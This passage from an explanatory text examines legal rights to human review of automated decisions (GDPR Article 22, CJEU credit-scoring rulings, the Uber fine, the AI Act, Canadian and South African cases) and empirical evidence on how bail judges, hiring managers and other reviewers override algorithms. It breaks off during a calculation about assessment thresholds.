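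## The view that a person must make the final decision, and the law built on it

An official sitting in Anna's kitchen would have noticed how frail her husband was, whatever the council knew when it set the points. Many people conclude that a person should make the final decision about somebody's care, job or income. They accept that a score can help, but want that person to be able to overrule it.

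One reason is that people should have a hearing before they lose something important. Anna can only answer the questions the council thought to put on the town's form, whereas in a conversation she could object to the questions themselves.

Another reason is that a person can see what the form leaves out. The town can add a question about frail spouses, as defenders of points tables point out, but somebody first has to notice that the question is missing, most likely someone who meets applicants. If the town stops sending people to visit, it loses its best source of information about what is wrong with the table.

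An applicant can also ask an official to explain a decision. Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones, as Caputo pointed out, but even a bad reason gives the applicant something to argue with. If an official writes that Anna's husband can help her wash, she can prove that he can't, whereas a refusal that only reports 45 points contains no claim about her husband for her to disprove.

None of this shows that people predict better than formulas, so the argument is weaker for predictions that somebody can check later than for a decision like Anna's. Some campaigners care more about a fair procedure than about a person's judgement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, uses its page *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) to call for due process and for government systems that people can interpret, explain and audit.

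### Article 22, phrase by phrase

French legislators wrote a version of this view into law in 1978, when they barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A European directive extended the idea beyond the courts in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018.

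The article gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), although the wording sounds like a right that people have to claim. An organisation can therefore break the law even if the person affected never objects, which helps people who don't know that software decided their case.

The regulation does not define "decision", and the court interprets the word broadly to cover any act that seriously affects someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. National regulators agree on common positions in the European Data Protection Board. According to the board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), even the software that chooses what a user sees on an online platform might make decisions in this sense if the consequences are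 serious.

The decision must be "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability. It is only one example of automated processing, so simple addition by a computer would count too. The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because an agency could pay someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. European regulators tried to close it in 2017 with guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token review". PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance also requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when the case warrants it. Australia's aged-care assessors would probably not count as meaningful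 human involvement.

Finally, the decision must have "legal effects" or affect the person "similarly significantly". Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Turning down a job applicant may not change the applicant's legal rights, but it can affect them just as much. Choosing which advertisement somebody sees usually has neither effect.

Article 22 makes exceptions if a fully automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the article, an organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include these rights as well. Decisions based on health or other sensitive data require either explicit consent or a law that serves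 a substantial public interest.

If Anna's town were in the EU, it would need a law that allowed a computer to refuse her. Her difficulty with washing is health data, so unless she explicitly consented, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest. She could then tell a member of staff about her husband, which is more than her appeal body allows.

However, Article 22 often secures less than its supporters want because of its exceptions. When an exception applies, the software makes the decision, and a person gets involved only if the applicant asks. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right. Article 22 also does not state how far a reviewer may depart from the rule. If a statute fixed the points and allowed no exceptions, a conscientious reviewer might listen to Anna for an hour and still give her 45 points.

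### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court case, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong.

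SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which facts counted or how much weight each had, because it considered these details trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender had made the decision in her case, but it could not explain a score that it hadn't calculated. Each company's position was reasonable by itself, but together they created an accountability sink.

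The CJEU ruled in December 2023, five years after OQ complained to the regulator, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score already affected the applicant significantly before anyone at the bank looked at her file. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company and the bank could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and the applicant could not get a useful explanation from either.

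The ruling gives duties to the company that chose the data and the weights. A scorer in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions before it may calculate such a score. If it relies on a national law, that law must require sound statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data and protection against discrimination. The German court doubted that German law was good enough, because it regulated how lenders used scores but not how agencies produced them. The bank remains accountable as well, and its refusal may also be an automated decision.

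In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomed the ruling but found a practical problem. A score of 85.96% may be a decision at a bank that automatically refuses everyone below 90%, but only information at a bank that weighs it against other facts. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how every client will use the score. Genicot suggests always treating credit agencies' scores as decisions. This would also remove the incentive the ruling gives agencies to encourage clients to glance at a few other facts so that the score no longer counts as a decision. American law already makes agencies disclose their scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

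Lower courts have made similar rulings. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that ran automatic credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### What the scorer has to explain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on a case about explanations of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

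According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person to understand the decision and challenge it. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation unrelated to the result. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not explain the decision to most people. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

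A company that claims a trade secret must submit the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. It may no longer simply refuse to answer. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

Anna's town could meet this standard in two sentences, by telling her that she had 45 points and needed 50, and that one night in hospital in the past year would have made up the difference. She would understand why she was refused, and she might notice how strange the table is. But the ruling only entitles people to know how a rule worked in their case, so it doesn't oblige anyone to defend the rule itself.

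### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22, over drivers who lost access to their work between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers went to the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

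The authority found that Uber's software used two kinds of threshold to deactivate drivers' accounts, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The software deactivated an account temporarily when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The deactivations counted as automated decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

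Uber disputes an important part of this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Toby Sterling of Reuters, who saw the decision dated 17 August, reported Uber's reply that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud, which its systems could impose for unnecessary detours, were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it is little help in estimating the total number of drivers affected. But Uber is right that the fine does not reflect the drivers' losses. The authority set it as a share of turnover, and it comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide revenue in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

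Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge in May 2026, so Uber may never pay the full amount. The drivers would not receive the money in any case. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Earlier, in April 2023, a Dutch appeal court ruled largely in favour of other drivers against Uber and its rival Ola, as Lomas (2023) reported in *The Netherlands*. The regulator did hold Uber accountable for the deactivations, but only six years after the complaint and long after Uber had stopped the practice.

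On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action. National authorities that volunteer will examine software that screens candidates and check whether employers respect Article 22 and applicants' right to information. After the SCHUFA ruling, the supplier of a screening score may be held responsible as well as the employer. Existing employees have gained a similar right to information in Spain, where a 2026 decree gives firms 30 working days to answer staff requests about the algorithms their employers use, according to Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*.

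### The AI Act and the British alternative

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers fewer systems than the GDPR but also applies to decisions in which a person takes a real part. It classes many uses of AI in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

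The Act also entitles people to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system seriously harms them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would cover the applicant with a score of 61 even if the recruiter had thought hard about the application before rejecting it.

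The Act would probably not help Anna, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, though a points table can do as much harm as a learned model. Legislators have also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

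Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since reversed the default in Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to let software make significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The tighter restrictions still apply to health and other sensitive data, so Anna would keep most of the older protection if she lived in Britain.

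For a bank customer the difference may be small, since the EU's contract exception can also allow a computer to decide first and a person to review the decision later. The main difference is that an EU company must be able to justify its use of automation even if no customer complains, while a British one can automate freely and wait for complaints. The British approach costs less and speeds up many harmless decisions, but it relies on people knowing their rights.

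The European Commission proposed a step in the same direction in November 2025. Its draft would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a company may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. PPC Land notes that the case against Uber would have looked different under the draft. Other places have made their own compromises. South Korea gives people a right to refuse an automated decision or ask for an explanation if it significantly affects their rights or duties. California's rules on automated decisions start to apply in January 2027.

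### South Africa's relief grant

Campaigners in South Africa used the constitution to challenge the rules of an entire benefit, whereas European cases mostly start with one refused customer or a group of drivers. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no income. Regulations introduced in April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that software looked for income in applicants' bank accounts and in government databases. The software could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for somebody else.

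The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes this to the new application process, but the regulations also determined who qualified, so some of those people may have lost the grant under the rules as written. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the campaigners, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, argue that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. If a third of the exclusions were wrong, the appeals corrected almost none of them, although a high failure rate on its own could mean that the first decisions were good.

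In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living and increase the grant over time. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*, the judge, Leonard Twala, found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of keeping people out.

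The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that one judge asked whether people who cannot afford a cellphone should have to apply online. The court had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. By then about 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had put a permanent replacement on hold until the ruling.

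A court victory would help far more people than any individual right to human review, but it would also cost far more. The Treasury's figure covers a higher grant and a wider group of recipients as well as the correction of mistakes. Unlike an official reviewing one application, judges who can overturn a rule for millions of people have to consider the national budget.

### Canada's impact levels and public register

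Canada requires more human involvement in decisions with higher stakes. Since 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. The questionnaire covers matters such as whether the system affects access to services and whether it uses sensitive data. Each answer has a weight, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Whether a person must decide therefore depends on another numerical rule. This rule has the same weakness as Anna's table, since somebody chose the weights and a system just below the threshold is not subject to the stricter duties.

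In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied how this looks to the people affected. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort applications for temporary visas by risk, and has published an impact assessment and an outside review of it. The researchers compared these documents, which emphasise safeguards and limited effects, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The applicants could not tell how the department had assessed them, so they compared cases and made up theories about what the system required. Many also described the long wait as a harm in itself, which the impact assessment hardly covers. People who post on Reddit are probably more worried than most applicants, but the published documents did not give them the information they were looking for.

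A system can also escape scrutiny because of how it is labelled. Immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense long visa files into short summaries. Lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals are generic and seem unconnected to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of the AI systems it uses, with 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe what each system can do, who developed it and where its data come from. They give much less detail on how staff use their discretion, what training they need or how they deal with uncertain results. The researchers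 conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability", which is close to Bovens's distinction between transparency and accountability.

The study examined the descriptions in the register, not the offices themselves, so staff may well have more discretion than the register shows. But a person who had been refused something and found the right entry among the 409 would often be unable to tell whether anyone had been free to decide otherwise.

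## What human reviewers do in practice

A law that lets officials override an automated result does not guarantee that they will use that power, or that decisions will improve when they do. It also leaves open whether the officials' presence changes who gets the blame. Much of the best evidence on whether officials override results, and whether doing so helps, comes from American bail judges, because courts keep good records and it is clear whether a released defendant turned up for trial.

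### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. It can lead a reviewer to leave a file unopened because the software didn't flag it. It can also lead a reviewer to follow advice that the evidence contradicts. A reviewer in Anna's town would make that second mistake if they read that her husband was too frail to lift her but still approved the refusal because 45 is less than 50.

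Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) compares 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise. In London, for example, police officers supervising a live face-recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, although nobody had told them to follow it.

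Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make it worse. In some of the experiments Green cites, people who saw an explanation trusted wrong recommendations more, and in one this happened even though the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. This is a problem for policies that rely on explanations to help reviewers. It is less of a problem for a right to explanation like the one in European law, because Anna has a strong reason to look for a mistake in her refusal, unlike an official whose many other files are a strong reason not to.

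People don't always defer, however. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score from an automated tool when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Their decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it. But a software fault gave some cases the wrong score, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. The workers also had other information about each report, which probably helped.

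Language models have made it harder to know whether an official got advice from a machine. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, particularly support for children with special educational needs. Several said that council staff secretly put case notes into ChatGPT and similar tools, and one reported that more than a thousand users a month were reaching ChatGPT through a council's network. If an official asks a chatbot what to do and then signs the decision, the file shows only a human decision, and a reviewer won't know there was a recommendation to check.

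### Cover for a mistake

Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested this idea on about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013.

Court staff there scored defendants with a 12-question checklist, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, an article on the study. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. Staff told the judge only the risk level. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money. It did not change the scoring or make any recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation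 by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation gave judges no new information about risk, because the risk levels were already available, but their decisions still changed. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Part of the increase occurred because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had previously used it in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the threshold.

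Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for visible mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After June 2011, a Kentucky judge who released the wrong person could blame the legislature.

The same logic can make judges harsher when a score favours detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made them follow the score more often without noticeably improving their decisions, since defendants' misconduct hardly changed during that period.

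The Kentucky results fit the idea of cover but don't prove it. Some judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, and others may have wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason. In another summary of the work, Albright refers more broadly to "the cost of certain decisions", which could include that effort.

Under any of these explanations, whoever writes the recommendation gains a good deal of power over people who are free to ignore it. Kentucky's legislators could have matched the judges' existing practice by recommending release for scores below 4, but they chose scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases. That was a political choice, and it is arguably better for elected legislators to defend it in public than for each judge to set bail according to how much blame they fear. However, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the state's risk assessment increased racial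 disparities in pretrial release.

So a right of override may change little if a reviewer who uses it has to take all the blame for what follows.

### When a careful reviewer adds mistakes

A reviewer can catch most of a rule's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose a rule decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes, but also overturns 10% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 95 mistakes. The review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 115, made up of 20 uncorrected mistakes and 95 new ones.

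Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of decisions that the rule gets wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. In the example, *f* would have to be below about 3.2%. If the rule were much worse and got 300 cases wrong, the same reviewer would reduce the mistakes to 190. Reviewers therefore need to be more careful the better the rule is, which is awkward, because agencies usually adopt a rule on the grounds that it is better than their staff.

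The formula counts every mistake equally, though many people would rather pay three applicants too much than leave one unable to wash. The value of review also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. People who contest a decision are more likely to have received a wrong one, so *e* is higher among appeals than among all cases. An official with ordinary judgement can therefore do much more good by reviewing appeals than by second-guessing every result, although reviewing only appeals leaves out people who never appeal.

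### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well 62 bail judges in a large American city used their power to override an algorithm's recommendations. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could ignore for any reason. In 37,855 cases, they overrode 18% of the recommendations: 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

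A judge may override because she prefers to release more people, or because she thinks the algorithm has misjudged a particular defendant. Only the second reason tests her judgement, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they compared the misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) of those 80 with that of the 80 the algorithm ranked safest. Some of the algorithm's 80 had been in jail, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same difficulty in New York. The researchers estimated those defendants' behaviour by looking at judges who released almost everyone with similar scores.

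On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by flipping a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case was irrelevant to the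 later defendants.

A court would probably do better to teach all its judges which extra facts are useful than to let only the best judges override. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify which judges were good, because the results for each individual were too imprecise. Age, party and experience did not help to identify the better judges, although those judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

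These judges also worked in conditions in which many good reviewers would do badly. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is good evidence against a blanket right to override a score from a desk, but we can infer much less from it about an official who visits Anna's house, asks questions and has a whole afternoon to do so.

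### Managers who override a hiring test

Employers have a similar problem when managers disagree with a test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them choose whom to hire. After the tests began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

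The firms cared about how long people stayed, because the first weeks were paid training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The test helped predict this. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, though they should have found better workers if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not measure. The researchers also checked output per hour at some of the firms and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

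The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a lower-rated applicant after every green applicant declined would appear to have overruled the test. Some managers may also have had unusually weak green applicants. The researchers tried to account for both problems, but comparing managers cannot show that a particular exception was wrong.

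The results give an employer that wants people to stay a reason to limit exceptions, or at least to compare each manager's exceptions with what happened later. They don't determine what applicants should be entitled to. An applicant rated red may have a good explanation for an odd answer and want a chance to give it, even if such conversations make the average hire slightly worse.

### Blame at the front desk

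A reviewer who adds little to the quality of a decision can still take the blame for it. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and the people who built or bought it.

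Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man after a face-recognition system wrongly matched his picture. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The detective deserved some of the blame, since he could have looked for other evidence before the arrest. But a chief who knows that a system is nearly always wrong should have to explain why his detectives use it, and punishing one of them doesn't explain that. Green argues that policies on human oversight encourage this kind of evasion, because they let agencies praise an algorithm for outperforming people and then defend it by saying that a person makes the decision. Austria's employment service, for example,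 has praised the precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers and, when critics objected, described it as a "second opinion".

Courts can also wrongly treat a judge's discretion as a substitute for checking whether a risk score is good enough. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the COMPAS risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should ask whether the score is good enough.

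In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury predicts that employers will create jobs for "meat shields", people who are accountable for the machine-learning systems they supervise. He mentions the people Meta hires to review automated moderation, lawyers who are penalised for submitting a language model's false statements to a court, and subcontractors whom a company can blame when the whole system goes wrong.

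This is a prediction, and his examples differ. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it, so a court that penalises her for citing an invented one is holding her to an ordinary professional duty. A moderator with a few seconds for each post and no say over the software is much closer to Elish's crumple zone. A court or regulator can't tell these situations apart by job title, so it has to find out how much time the person had, what they could see and what happened to colleagues who disagreed.

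### A target of 1 per cent

A lawsuit in Minnesota may provide this kind of evidence about the American insurer UnitedHealth. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need care in places such as rehabilitation centres after leaving hospital. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that the company had used the algorithm to wrongly deny care.

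The lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so if the goal applied to each patient, an employee who met it could not have added a day. If it applied to an average, the employee could have given one patient more time only if others had less.

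UnitedHealth disputes this account. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, said the tool is a guide for care providers and families and is not used to decide coverage. Optum says coverage depends on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if that is formally correct, employees who applied those criteria may have known what number their managers hoped to see.

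No court had ruled on the allegation by September 2026. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents could show whether the target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

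The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of other patients. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because in September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add to its defence, gave the families' experts more time and asked both sides to propose other new deadlines, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

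If STAT's account is right, the employees were formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm but had a strong reason not to. A patient who asked for a human decision would have received one that was almost the same as the algorithm's.

### Agents and the point of oversight

Each of these reviewers had a single score or recommendation to check. An AI agent instead carries out a series of actions, such as searching records, writing to people and filling in forms. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five classes according to their consequences for values such as accountability. The classes range from hand-coded rules, like Anna's points table, to agents, which have their own class.

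Suppose Anna's town lets an agent prepare its decisions. The agent reads her form, requests her hospital records and opens a letter from her doctor, which says she "needs some support" in the bathroom. It takes this to mean that she can wash by herself, gives her 20 points instead of 45 and drafts a refusal. An official then sees a tidy summary and a score well below 50. The important step was interpreting the letter, and the official will miss it unless they read the letter and repeat the assessment themselves.

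Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 30 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Some of these errors will be harmless, but a reviewer can't tell which from the final page. The town could make an official approve every step, but 200 cases a day would mean 6,000 approvals, and the official would soon approve them without reading. Approval at the end can also come too late, for example if the agent has already stopped Anna's existing payments.

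Most oversight has to happen before the agent starts. Managers and engineers decide which records it may open, what it may do without asking and when it must stop. They can require a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo, or whenever a result depends on how the agent interprets a vague phrase. Afterwards, auditors can follow a sample of cases step by step if the agent keeps a full record.

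An agent's designers also decide when an official sees the case, which takes the change that Bovens and Zouridis saw in Dutch offices further. If the designers choose badly, the official who gives final approval is unlikely to notice. A forum that wants an explanation should therefore start with the designers.

### What a real review needs

A review is real only if the reviewer could safely have reached a different result. For that, the reviewer first needs time. An official who has to review 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to check that Anna's points add up but not to telephone her.

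The reviewer also needs information that the score leaves out. The best bail judges seem to have beaten the algorithm by using such information well. Somebody who sees only the inputs and the total can do little except repeat the calculation or guess. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. A town could try this cheaply by hiding the score until the reviewer has read the file and written down a preliminary decision.

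A reviewer has authority if they can change the outcome when every input is correct but the rule is wrong for the case. Australia's aged-care assessors can't make such a change.

The last requirement, that nobody suffers for disagreeing, is the hardest to meet. Even if an employer sets no targets for agreement with the system, reviewers will notice that a mistaken override is easy to blame on one person and a mistaken approval isn't. A quota for disagreements would be no better, because reviewers would overturn good decisions to fill it. A fairer method is to audit random samples of both approvals and overrides, so that a reviewer who approves Anna's refusal without reading her file can also be asked to explain that decision.

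Agencies reasonably want written reasons for overrides, to guard against favouritism and poor judgement. Those reasons should also go to whoever maintains the rule, who might not otherwise hear about husbands like Anna's.

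## What happens to people near a threshold

Anna missed her town's threshold by 5 points and got nothing, while her neighbour reached it exactly and got the full allowance. An official who judged how much help Anna needed could have paid her most of the allowance, or paid all of it for six months and then visited again. A threshold allows only two outcomes, so a small difference in people's scores can lead to a large difference in what they receive.

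### One point worth $10,261

Under the official budgets for Australia's Support at Home programme from 1 July 2026, level 4 is worth $30,468.51 a year and level 5 is worth $40,729.53, a difference of $10,261.02. The IAT's method is more complicated than adding up points, but suppose it gave each person a score from 0 to 100, with level 4 covering scores from 50 to 59 and level 5 starting at 60. One more point would then add $10,261.02 a year for a person on 59 and nothing for a person on 58.

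The number of levels affects the size of the steps. The programme that Support at Home replaced had four levels instead of eight, and at current rates the step from its level 2 to its level 3 is $23,326.98 a year. Most steps are now less than half that, although the step from level 7 to level 8, which affects the people with the greatest needs, is still $20,477.12. In the case of the petition about the partner with a brain tumour, the relevant budgets at current rates are $43,148.74 a year for the old level 3 and $22,536.81 for the new level 3.

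### Two assessors, two scores

No assessor measures need exactly. Suppose that different assessors' scores for the same person vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that their errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve. A person whose true score is 59 reaches the threshold of 60 if the assessor errs upwards by at least 1 point, which is half a standard deviation. The chance of that is

P(error ≥ 1) = P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) = 1 − 0.691 = 0.309

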